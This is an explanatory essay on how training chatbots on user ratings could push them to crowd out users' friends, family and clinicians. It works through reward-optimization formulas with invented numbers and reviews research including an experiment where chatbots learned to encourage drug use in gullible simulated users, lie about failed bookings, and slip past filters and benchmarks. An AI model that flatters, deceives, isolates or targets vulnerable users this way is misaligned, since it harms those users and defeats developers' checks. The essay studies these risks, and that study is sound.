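# Conversational behaviors by which a rating-optimized assistant could crowd out other support

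## Four behaviors, and why training on ratings could favor them

People use chatbots built on large language models for code, homework and letters, and some also turn to them about loneliness, quarrels and worry. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite US surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some of these people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Others use a companion chatbot, which a company builds or markets as a friend, partner or character for a continuing relationship.

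The same people may also have other support, such as friends, relatives, a doctor or a crisis line. A chatbot can steer a person toward this support or away from it. Crowding out means that the chatbot's conduct causes someone to use other support less. The term doesn't cover a person who already had nobody to call when they started using a chatbot.

A rating-optimized assistant is a chatbot trained to write replies that its users rate highly, for instance with a thumbs-up. The worry is that a user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that later contributes to the loss of a friend. Four behaviors fit that description: approving of withdrawal from friends, siding with the user against family, failing to refer the user to a clinician, and claiming to be the only one who understands.

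### What the four behaviors look like

A chatbot approves of withdrawal when it supports a user's decision to pull away from friends, or suggests doing so. For example, a student might write that two friends went to a concert without asking her, and that she plans to skip their usual Friday dinner. The chatbot could reply, "That really hurts. You don't owe them your Friday. People who value you don't leave you out, so stay in and look after yourself." A different reply could be just as warm, "That really hurts, especially hearing about it afterwards. You may not feel like dinner, and that's all right. Would you want to ask one of them what happened?" The first reply is suspect because it judges two people on one missed invitation, when the chatbot knows almost nothing about them. It would be decent advice if those friends had mocked her for a year. And if a user simply wants a quiet evening,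 the chatbot doesn't need to persuade them to go out.

It also matters whether the user or the chatbot raised the idea. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. In that analysis, the chatbot is an "enabler" when it supports harmful behavior that the user began and an "instigator" when it encourages the user to cause harm. The student already had her plan, so a chatbot that cheered it on would be an enabler at most.

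A chatbot can side against a user's family when the user describes a quarrel. Suppose a man writes that his mother never supports him, and that when he told her he was leaving a steady job, she answered with a list of risks. The chatbot could reply, "She's trying to control you. You've outgrown her approval, and you'd be happier telling her less." Or it could reply, "It stings to bring someone news like that and get a list of risks. I've only heard a little of this, so I can't tell whether she's controlling or frightened for you. What do you wish she understood?" Taking his side on so little information is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests justify.

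If the mother instead takes his wages and hits him, the even-handed reply becomes the dangerous one, because it nudges him back toward her. In a good reply, the assistant would say plainly that this is abuse, support his wish for distance, and help him find a relative, friend or service that can protect him, so that he gains other support as he withdraws from her.

Failing to refer is harder to spot because it is an omission. A referral directs the user to a clinician, crisis line or trusted person, either by naming one or by helping the user make contact. Suppose a woman has slept four hours a night for two months and has started to dread work. "That sounds exhausting. Come and talk to me every night before bed and we'll get through it together" is warm but doesn't direct her to any other help. "That sounds exhausting, and two months is a long time. It's worth telling a doctor. Shall we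 write down what you'd say at the appointment?" is just as warm, and it does. The assistant wouldn't need to mention a doctor if she had slept badly for one night before an exam, or if she already had a therapist and only wanted a breathing exercise. A referral can also be a poor reply if it only gives a phone number and ends the conversation.

The last behavior is claiming to understand the user as nobody else does. Suppose a user writes that the chatbot gets her better than her husband does. A reply that crowds him out agrees and goes further: "I do. He sees the wife he wants. I see all of you." A reply that leaves room for him might be: "I'm glad it helps to talk here. Some things are easier to say to a program that can't be hurt by them. Is there any part of this you'd like him to know?" It is hard to think of a case where the chatbot's claim would be right, since it has no way to check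 who else understands the user. A narrower remark can be accurate. A gay teenager in a hostile town may well have nobody nearby who understands, and a chatbot could acknowledge that and mention a support group.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) includes prompts of this last kind among its 368 test messages, which are based on themes in Reddit posts about AI companionship. One message thanks the chatbot for being "the only one who truly understands me". In the published extracts, from mid-2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet encouraged the user to nurture human ties as well, and Microsoft's Phi-4 mentioned professional counselors. OpenAI's o3-mini offered to listen at any time but added that the user deserved care from people nearby. Google's Gemma-3 answered that the message brightened its day, "in a manner of speaking", and invited the user to go on. None of the four claimed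 to be the only one who understood the user. Accepting a compliment falls well short of that claim, and *INTIMA* has separate labels for agreeing without nuance and for placing the AI above human alternatives. Its labels for the opposite tendency include redirecting the user to people and admitting that the system cannot replace a licensed professional.

A single reply rarely shows whether a chatbot is doing any of this. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one supportive message may be appropriate while repeated encouragement to withdraw may not, so a test that scores replies one at a time can miss the risk. They also distinguish behavior from harm, and do not treat reliance as bad in itself. In 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, they found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% and visible relational harm in 10.5%. The signs of overreliance came from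 what users wrote, such as repeatedly turning to the chatbot for comfort, and appeared in under a tenth of users' messages.

### How a thumbs-up becomes training

Developers first train a model to predict text from a large amount of writing, then tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developers score them with reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

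The scores usually come from a reward model. Human labelers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model, a second program, to predict those choices and score new replies (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Ratings from ordinary users can replace or supplement the labelers' choices. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for companies to want user ratings: the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and ratings let a company tailor replies to the individual.

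However, users rate very little of what they read. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta found that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the company assistant's messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. So training can use a predicted rating for each practice reply instead of asking a person to rate it.

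Training hard on any such score can push a model into strange territory, so the standard objective includes a brake. Write x for the conversation so far, y for a reply, r for the reward, π₀ for the starting model and π for the new one. Training then looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of a reply's new probability over its old one, averaged over the replies the new model writes. It equals zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model shifts toward replies it used to write rarely. β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

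π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

We can apply this to the student and her Friday dinner, using invented numbers. Replies that approve of withdrawal make up 5% of what the starting model writes, and users give them a thumbs-up 80% of the time. Replies that encourage contact make up the other 95% and get a thumbs-up 60% of the time. The reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, and β is 0.05.

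| Kind of reply | Starting share | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share × exp(reward/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of withdrawal | 5% | 0.80 | 8,886,111 | 444,306 | 74% |
| Encourages contact | 95% | 0.60 | 162,755 | 154,617 | 26% |

The jump is large because training multiplies the odds of the approving reply by exp(0.20/0.05), which is e⁴, or about 55. The odds start at 1 to 19 and end near 2.9 to 1. A 20-point gap in approval was enough to cause this, even though most users liked the encouraging reply too. Nobody in the example wants the student to lose her friends, and no engineer chose the outcome.

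The divergence penalty keeps the approving share at 74% instead of 100%. Leaving the model unchanged gives an objective of 0.610. Switching entirely to the approving reply raises the expected reward to 0.80, but the penalty subtracts 0.15, leaving 0.650. The 74% mixture scores 0.665, the highest possible value. The share also depends heavily on β. It would reach only about 12% at β = 0.2, about 28% at 0.1, and more than 99% at 0.02.

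Real replies are more varied than two kinds with one reward each, so the general condition is a little subtler. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that this sort of training increases a trait when replies with the trait are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. Under light training, the trait increases if replies with it earn a higher reward on average. Under heavy training, a few extremely well-rated replies can increase the trait even if replies with it do worse on average. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value in their paper means stronger optimization.) Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never writes replies with the trait. The theorem also applies to withdrawal from friends, but the measurements don't, because the experiments tested agreement with false beliefs.

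The formula also applies to each conversation separately, so training can favor the approving reply in some conversations even if the average user wouldn't reward it. If one person in fifty would reward that reply, and the conversation gives clues to who that person is, the share of approving replies can rise in those conversations and stay low everywhere else. Feedback gaming means winning good ratings by harmful means. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can win good ratings from them this way, and the chatbots they trained on simulated ratings learned to single such users out.

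A stronger KL penalty would help only partly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits how much damage a wrong reward can do but does not correct the reward. Some recent training drops the penalty altogether, although the paper's examples come from training on reasoning, where errors in the reward are of a different kind.

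### What the rating leaves out

The student reads the approving reply on a Tuesday evening and gives it a thumbs-up within seconds. She skips dinner with her friends that Friday and the next, and six weeks later they have stopped inviting her. By then, the interface gives her no way to link her loneliness to that reply, and she may not make the connection herself. Her friends also lost something, but they could never rate the reply.

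The reward r(x, y) includes none of that, and this omission causes all of the harm in the example. The reward depends on the conversation and the reply, and the rater is the same person who gave the only account of the quarrel. Suppose we could count the lost friendship as a penalty of, say, 0.3 of a thumbs-up and subtract it. The approving reply's reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the same formula with the same β would reduce its share from 5% to about 0.7%.

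Williams and colleagues give several reasons why ratings mislead, and three apply here: people like validation, they rate answers before the consequences occur, and they do not see everything relevant to the answer. In a notice about a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI conceded the point about timing, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A forum post reproduces the notice as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

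But the gap between 80% and 60% is an assumption, and real users might rate the other way. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and many people can tell when a friend is flattering them rather than helping. Williams and colleagues expect that in real therapy-like conversations, a significant fraction of users would rate a difficult truth above validation of something they know is harmful.

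The evidence on how users rate referrals is mixed. Han and colleagues observed that users rarely react well to a refusal, even a proper one, which suggests they may also dislike a reply like "this is a question for your doctor". But in one of their sample comparisons, where a user was having a bad day, the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart was the one that added a list of support resources. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to assume that referrals always lower ratings.

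### Ratings and engagement

A company might optimize for ratings or for engagement, and people often confuse the two. A rating is a user's judgment of a reply. An engagement measure records what users do, such as how long they stay, how many messages they send, and whether they come back the next day. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account by Meta's engineers of the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, treats thumbs-up reactions as a separate signal from engagement. It defines engagement breadth as the average share of periods in which a user is active at all, and engagement depth as the average amount of activity among those who are active.

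Ratings and engagement tend to rise together. In Han and colleagues' data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But optimizing for ratings can work against engagement. When the team put the heaviest weight on predicted hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so training favored goodbyes, which training to maximize time spent would be unlikely to do.

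Nie and colleagues also found that thumbs-up clustered at the ends of conversations, where flattery is common, and concluded that models of such signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They used these models only to help choose training examples, and based their main reward on trained annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging.

Training on time spent and training on ratings would reward the four behaviors differently. Time spent would directly reward a student's empty Friday night, because staying home gives her more hours to chat. A thumbs-up rewards an approving reply only because it pleases her, even if she then closes the app and goes to bed. Evidence that a company pursued engagement is therefore weak evidence about ratings. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks,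 but does watch whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A return visit looks the same whether the chatbot helped the user or the user has nobody else left. OpenAI also promises better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but that is only an aim. A longer chat log might not show the loss of other support either. The live tests of Nie and colleagues ran for seven days each, and a neglected friendship can easily last longer than that.

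### Three questions for any case

An experimenter can check whether a behavior occurred by printing every reply. But a lawsuit, such as those against Character.AI and OpenAI over users' deaths, opens with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations before any court has tested them and includes only the chat excerpts the plaintiff chose. The same sentence can be right for an abused son and wrong for an annoyed one, so judging an excerpt fairly requires the conversation around it and some knowledge of the family.

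The formula shows that ratings could have caused the behavior. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward in training, but they stress that an incentive does not guarantee the behavior. Training may stop too early, or the system may never try the reply that would have earned a higher reward. The behavior can also arise without the incentive, because language models imitate human writing, which often includes lovers insisting that nobody else understands. A company's instructions to play a devoted partner could also produce it. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing versions of one model that differ only in how much weight training gives to ratings. Han and colleagues ran such a comparison at three weights, but they examined tone, helpfulness and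 safety and did not count any of the four behaviors.

To judge whether the assistant's behavior reduced other support, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues explain that a person's earlier state is a poor baseline because people change anyway. Friendships, for example, lapse for reasons unrelated to software. Loneliness can also come first, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with fewer close ties were more likely to form companion-like relationships with chatbots. A survey that finds heavy users isolated could therefore mean that chatbot use isolates people or that isolated people use chatbots more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such observational findings cannot establish whether chatbots displace human relationships. To know whether the approving reply made the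 student lose her friends, we would have to know whether she would have gone to dinner without it, given that she had already decided to skip dinner when she started typing.

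## An experiment that trained chatbots on simulated user ratings

To test whether training on ratings can make a chatbot harm its users, Williams and colleagues trained a well-behaved chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They released their paper in November 2024 and revised it in 2025. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only some users wanted this, it still gave sensible advice to the others.

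### How the training worked

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The team placed it in four settings. In therapy-talk, a user brings a personal problem to a chatbot therapist. In booking-assistance, a user wants to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error. In action-advice, a user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. In political-questions, a user asks about a charged topic. The settings contain 28 sub-environments, 12 of them in therapy-talk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, so no training run had to repeat one.

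In therapy-talk, a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. No human rated the replies. The team treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both groups.

A user who taps a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on a single reply. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. As before, x is the conversation so far, y a reply, π₀ the starting model and π the new one. KTO first computes

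r = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point, z, is the average of r over the replies that the new model writes, which is the KL divergence again. Each labeled reply then has a value:

λ₁ · σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up

λ₂ · σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each kind of label. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value, so replies with a thumbs-up become more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a reply far above the reference point has little further effect on training. A larger β flattens the curve sooner, which keeps the new model closer to the old one.

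Williams and colleagues repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. In each round, they ran new conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, collected new ratings and trained it again.

The repetition helps to explain how a safety-trained model could become so harmful. At the start it wrote almost no harmful replies in therapy-talk, and training can only reward replies that the model writes, but each round can build on the last. In the invented example about the student and her Friday dinner, a 20-point lead in approval multiplied a reply's odds by about 55. If a harmful reply with that lead began at one in 10,000 and each round started from the latest model, its probability would reach about 0.5% after one round, 23% after two and 94% after three. KTO follows a different formula, so these figures only illustrate the compounding. In the experiment, harmful behavior appeared within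 a few rounds and then grew more extreme. The team got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, with a simpler method that just imitates the top-rated conversations, so KTO itself is probably not the cause.

### Two percent of users

A therapy-talk conversation opens with notes on the user's age, job, problem, history and character traits, as if the app had saved them from earlier sessions. The user then writes a few sentences, the chatbot replies once, and the conversation ends.

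In the first runs, every simulated user wanted approval for a harmful plan. The team considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk and split the users into gameable and non-gameable groups. Claude wrote traits implying that the gameable users were "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist" and easy to convince, and that the others were independent. The rating instructions also differed. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision, while non-gameable users wanted it to advise against overspending.

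One published pair of replies is to a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days, is exhausted, and is thinking of using some to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the trained chatbot told him that he needed the drug to keep his job. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it congratulated him on his three days and suggested exercise or meditation.

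That chatbot was trained on a population in which 10% of users were gameable, but the same split appeared when only 2% were. In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues add that the harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. They suggest that it depends on the number of examples rather than the percentage. If so, being rare would do little to protect gameable users of a popular product, since 2% of 100 million users is two million people.

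The invented example, with the same starting share of 5% and β of 0.05, can show why the other 98% of users don't outvote the 2%. Suppose 2% of users prefer the harmful reply by 20 points, everyone else prefers the other reply by 20 points, and the model can tell the two groups apart.

| Users | Share of all users | Harmful replies before training | Harmful replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
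| Prefer the harmful reply | 2% | 5% | 74% |
| Prefer the other reply | 98% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 5% | 1.6% |

If a company read one conversation from each of 1,000 random users after training the chatbot on ratings, it would find about 16 harmful replies, down from 50 before. About 15 of the 16 would have gone to the 20 gameable users in the sample. A company that tracked only the average would see harmful replies fall by about two-thirds and might reasonably conclude that the training had made the chatbot safer.

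If the model can't tell the groups apart, the majority's dislike determines how it responds to everyone, and the harmful share falls to about 0.1%. The damage in this example comes from the model's ability to adapt to the person it is talking to, which people usually want from an assistant.

Williams and colleagues tested how much a chatbot needs to know about users to target the gameable ones, using populations in which half the users were gameable. In one test the notes said nothing about gullibility, and the only difference was that gameable users liked red things and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The team thinks the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. In another test there were no notes and the opening messages revealed little. The chatbot had difficulty telling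 the groups apart in one turn but not in two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to learn which group a user belonged to during a two-turn conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A companion chatbot with months of messages from one person would have far more information to use.

### Two remedies that mostly failed

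The team tried to keep the benefits of ratings while removing the harm. They first mixed in safety data, meaning existing collections of human judgments about which answers are harmless and helpful. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. This was probably because the chatbot could do well on both kinds of data by answering safely when a prompt resembled the safety data and harmfully when it came from the therapy app.

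They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They gave it a short instruction in one version, a long list of principles in another, and a five-point scale of harm in a third. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best and none was reliable.

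The failure in therapy-talk is more surprising because the filter flagged most of the harmful replies there. The chatbot learned to write them anyway, and by the end the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. In their post, Williams and colleagues explain that the replies that got through still differed a little, and that users rated the slightly worse ones higher. The chatbot appears to have extrapolated from these small differences to extreme behavior it had never been rewarded for.

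The same could happen with the student and her friends, although the experiment didn't test this. A filter would probably block a reply that called her friends toxic but allow "a quiet evening sounds lovely", which is often good advice. If users consistently rated that reply above "would you want to ask them what happened?", training might lead the chatbot to give the harsher replies, even though the filter had removed every example of them.

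The filter failed differently in the booking-assistance task. A chatbot trained without it learned to lie that a booking had gone through. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather, and the filter mostly missed this. For crowding out other support, this result is arguably more worrying than the drug advice, because a chatbot could use the same mild approach to discourage someone from seeing friends.

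If the team had applied the filter to the finished chatbot's replies instead of its training data, it would have blocked most of the openly harmful ones in therapy-talk. A company could filter both the training data and the replies.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

A developer would normally test a chatbot before release, so the team ran their trained models through public benchmarks. Two of these measured sycophancy. One uses 1,070 quiz questions to test whether the model changes its answer when the user states an opinion. The other uses 210 arguments, poems and math solutions to test whether the model's comments are kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. A third counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences.

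On the benchmarks, sycophancy and toxicity rose only slightly when every user in therapy-talk was gameable, and the scores matched the original model's when 2% were. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have trusted the chatbot more even though it was just as dangerous.

This is to be expected from the table above. A quiz question contains no sign of a dependent user, so the benchmark measures how the chatbot treats the 98%. A reader of Williams and colleagues' post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included the cues. The reply was that the scores would probably get much worse, and that a company could afford to run such tests on every user's stored memory, though it would probably still miss some cases.

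The benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. *CoMPASS* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether a chatbot encourages parasocial attachment, meaning a bond the chatbot can't return. It treats this as separate from sycophancy, since a chatbot can agree with a false sum without deepening anyone's attachment. A chatbot that claimed to be the only one who understood the user could pass a sycophancy test, because making that claim doesn't require agreeing with anything.

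Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behavior rose sharply in those models too. They tuned these runs less carefully and regard the results as a lower bound. But all the models in the experiment are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from it how today's models would respond to the same training.

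### From drugs and theft to friends and family

An obvious objection is that the experiment was circular, because the chatbot learned to give the approval that the team had told the simulated users to want. The authors reply that some real people do rate this way, and that a small minority of them is enough to produce the behavior. They add that a trial with real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

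This answers one version of the objection well. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained on user ratings will learn to identify such users if they exist, which was far from certain for a model with safety training. But it can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for turning them against their friends, or whether a chatbot could identify those people from their messages.

The harms were also different. "Social isolation" was one of the 12 topics in therapy-talk, alongside drinking, gambling, theft and violence, so the chatbot was trained with some users who were withdrawing from others. But the team reports harm for the 12 topics combined. The judge, again GPT-4o-mini, was also poor at spotting mild harm. It often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless there was evidence that the user was gullible, so it could easily have missed encouragement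 to skip a dinner.

Two published replies come closer to siding against family. A woman wanted a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent but had promised her partner she would cut back. The chatbot answered, "Don't let your partner's concerns hold you back". In its written reasoning before the reply, it listed building "a strong and dependent relationship" with her as one of its aims. In another test, the chatbot recommended methamphetamine to a married man and told him that his marriage was probably holding him back. The team chose these examples because they were striking. It also used an extreme prompt to draw out the reasoning, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply. The examples show that this kind of training can produce such remarks, but not how often it does.

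The experiment provides the least evidence about referrals, which the team didn't measure. The instructions for the simulated therapy users said that they hated replies that refused to engage or felt scripted. Such users could easily find a stock sentence about seeking professional help scripted, so the raters may have been biased against referrals. In the "good" reply to the restaurant owner, the chatbot offered to make a plan with him and said that it was there to support him, but it didn't mention a doctor, an addiction service or his family. That counted as appropriate behavior in this experiment, even though the chatbot failed to send him to other support.

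### What later work adds

The closest follow-up with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned and chatted with four models without knowing which was which. The first was the original model, the second was trained on everybody's ratings together, and the third was also trained on each person's own ratings. The fourth did not have this training but had a description of the user in its instructions.

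People preferred the two trained models to the original by about four to six points out of 100. The trained models were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 on a ten-point scale, and more relationship-seeking, by 0.63. Relationship-seeking means acting as a social companion, for example by claiming shared experiences or fostering an emotional connection. Even when the researchers held reply length and other traits constant, people rewarded sycophancy and relationship-seeking, although they rewarded specific, tailored content more than either.

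So training on real ratings did move a chatbot in the direction the theory predicts. The shift was much smaller than in the simulations, and it included nothing like advice to take drugs. Differences in method could explain this. Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, most of their raters were presumably not looking for approval of a harmful plan, and there were no repeated rounds of training in which a small change could grow. Training on each person's own ratings also added little to training on everyone's, which suggests that this model did not tailor itself strongly to individuals. But the trait scores are averages, which would hide a change that affected only 2% of users.

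The study also tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones but were much worse at predicting individual preferences. When they held their own conversations, they picked the same favorite as the real person 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also valued relationship-seeking less than real people did. If that holds for other simulated users, experiments like the one by Williams and colleagues may underestimate how much real ratings favor a chatbot that acts like a close friend.

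When Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on live feedback to get more hearts, its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and its safety score also fell. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports better results for individual users after training on their real conversations, long-term history and written comments. It recommends running the method continuously on a deployed model. That would again involve repeated rounds of training, but with real people instead of simulated ones, and would give the model a long record of each person.

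The original experiment was also limited to conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short version. They predict that better methods will change this, but they haven't shown it. The short format is more realistic than it may seem, because Nie and colleagues, who build Meta's character chatbots, also train on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed.

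Other researchers have studied long conversations without training a chatbot on them. *FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy over several turns in three recent models and found failure rates of roughly 40% to 70%, depending on the model. These rates barely changed when a stronger model played the user, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on the choice of simulated user. But the benchmark's second measure changed sharply, so this doesn't hold for every behavior. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Users more often ended up confident in something false when the chatbot was sycophantic more often. In that model, the harm builds up across replies, so a test of single replies would understate it.

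A different approach is to change what the rating measures. *Position* (2026) argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode that rewards long-term well-being, using signals such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal. For the student, this would mean asking her about that Friday some weeks later. Regret alone might not be enough, because if the chatbot had convinced her that her friends were bad for her, she might be glad to have lost them.

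## Two deployed chatbots trained on user signals: Chai and ChatGPT

Chai Research and OpenAI have both described what happened when they steered widely used chatbots with signals from users. In 2023, Chai published an experiment on its companion app, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. OpenAI published two accounts of a ChatGPT update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Chai relied mainly on users' behavior, while OpenAI added a reward for what users said they liked.

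### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted people to have longer conversations with a chatbot and return more often. They used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, which they had tuned on novels because tuning it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Paying people to judge replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took labels from users' past behavior in the app, using 50 million partial conversations.

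They tried three signals. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and the last one or more replies before the user left counted as failures. A reply also counted as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

The team trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the recent conversation. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself was not retrained, which limits how far its behavior could change. If 5% of the chatbot's replies to the student who plans to skip her Friday dinner approve of her plan, and the reward model always prefers those, the app would send her an approving reply about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With 16 candidates, it would do so 56% of the time. Chai tried 16,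 and conversations became about 14% longer than with four, but the extra computing cost too much.

The share would then stay at 19% because the chatbot still writes approving replies 5% of the time. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, each round of training built on the last. Irvine and colleagues hoped to do something similar later by alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations.

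To measure the reward model's effect, the researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without it. Short tests ran for about 12 hours and measured conversation length. A longer test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
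| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The percentages are relative to the group without a reward model, so a gain of 30% would raise a retention rate of 10% to 13%. The signal that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. Asking for another reply is similar to giving a thumbs-down, and avoiding replies that prompted this request brought many more people back without making them talk much longer.

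The star ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating did little to distinguish unusually good replies from ordinary ones.

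Some of the paper's details are unreliable. The abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The text still has an "X" in places where a number should be. But the groups were large and randomly assigned, so it's fairly safe to conclude that choosing replies by user signals kept more people on the app.

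Irvine and colleagues didn't measure how this affected users' other relationships. They also didn't report what the chosen replies said or how users felt after a month, so people may have returned because the stories were better or because the characters had talked them out of seeing their friends. The team released the conversations and labels, so a researcher could check whether people kept writing after a reply that criticized their friends. But that would only show what kept people in the chat, since the data don't cover the rest of their lives.

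### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, made it the default model in ChatGPT, and issued five major updates to it over the next year. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. According to OpenAI's longer account on May 2, the April 2025 update included changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and the freshness of its data.

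One of the changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI already scored replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy until then.

Adding a new reward can do this even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the older signals score the reply that encourages the student to contact her friends 0.10 higher than the approving reply, a thumbs-up reward scores the approving reply 0.20 higher, and training uses a weighted average of the two. With the same starting share of 5% and β of 0.05 as in the earlier example, training on the older signals alone would cut the approving reply's share to 0.7%. If thumbs-up made up 20% of the reward, the share would still fall, to 2.3%. At 50% it would rise to 12.5%, and at 80% to 46%. The share rises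 when thumbs-up makes up more than a third of the reward. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give its real weights or describe the main signal.

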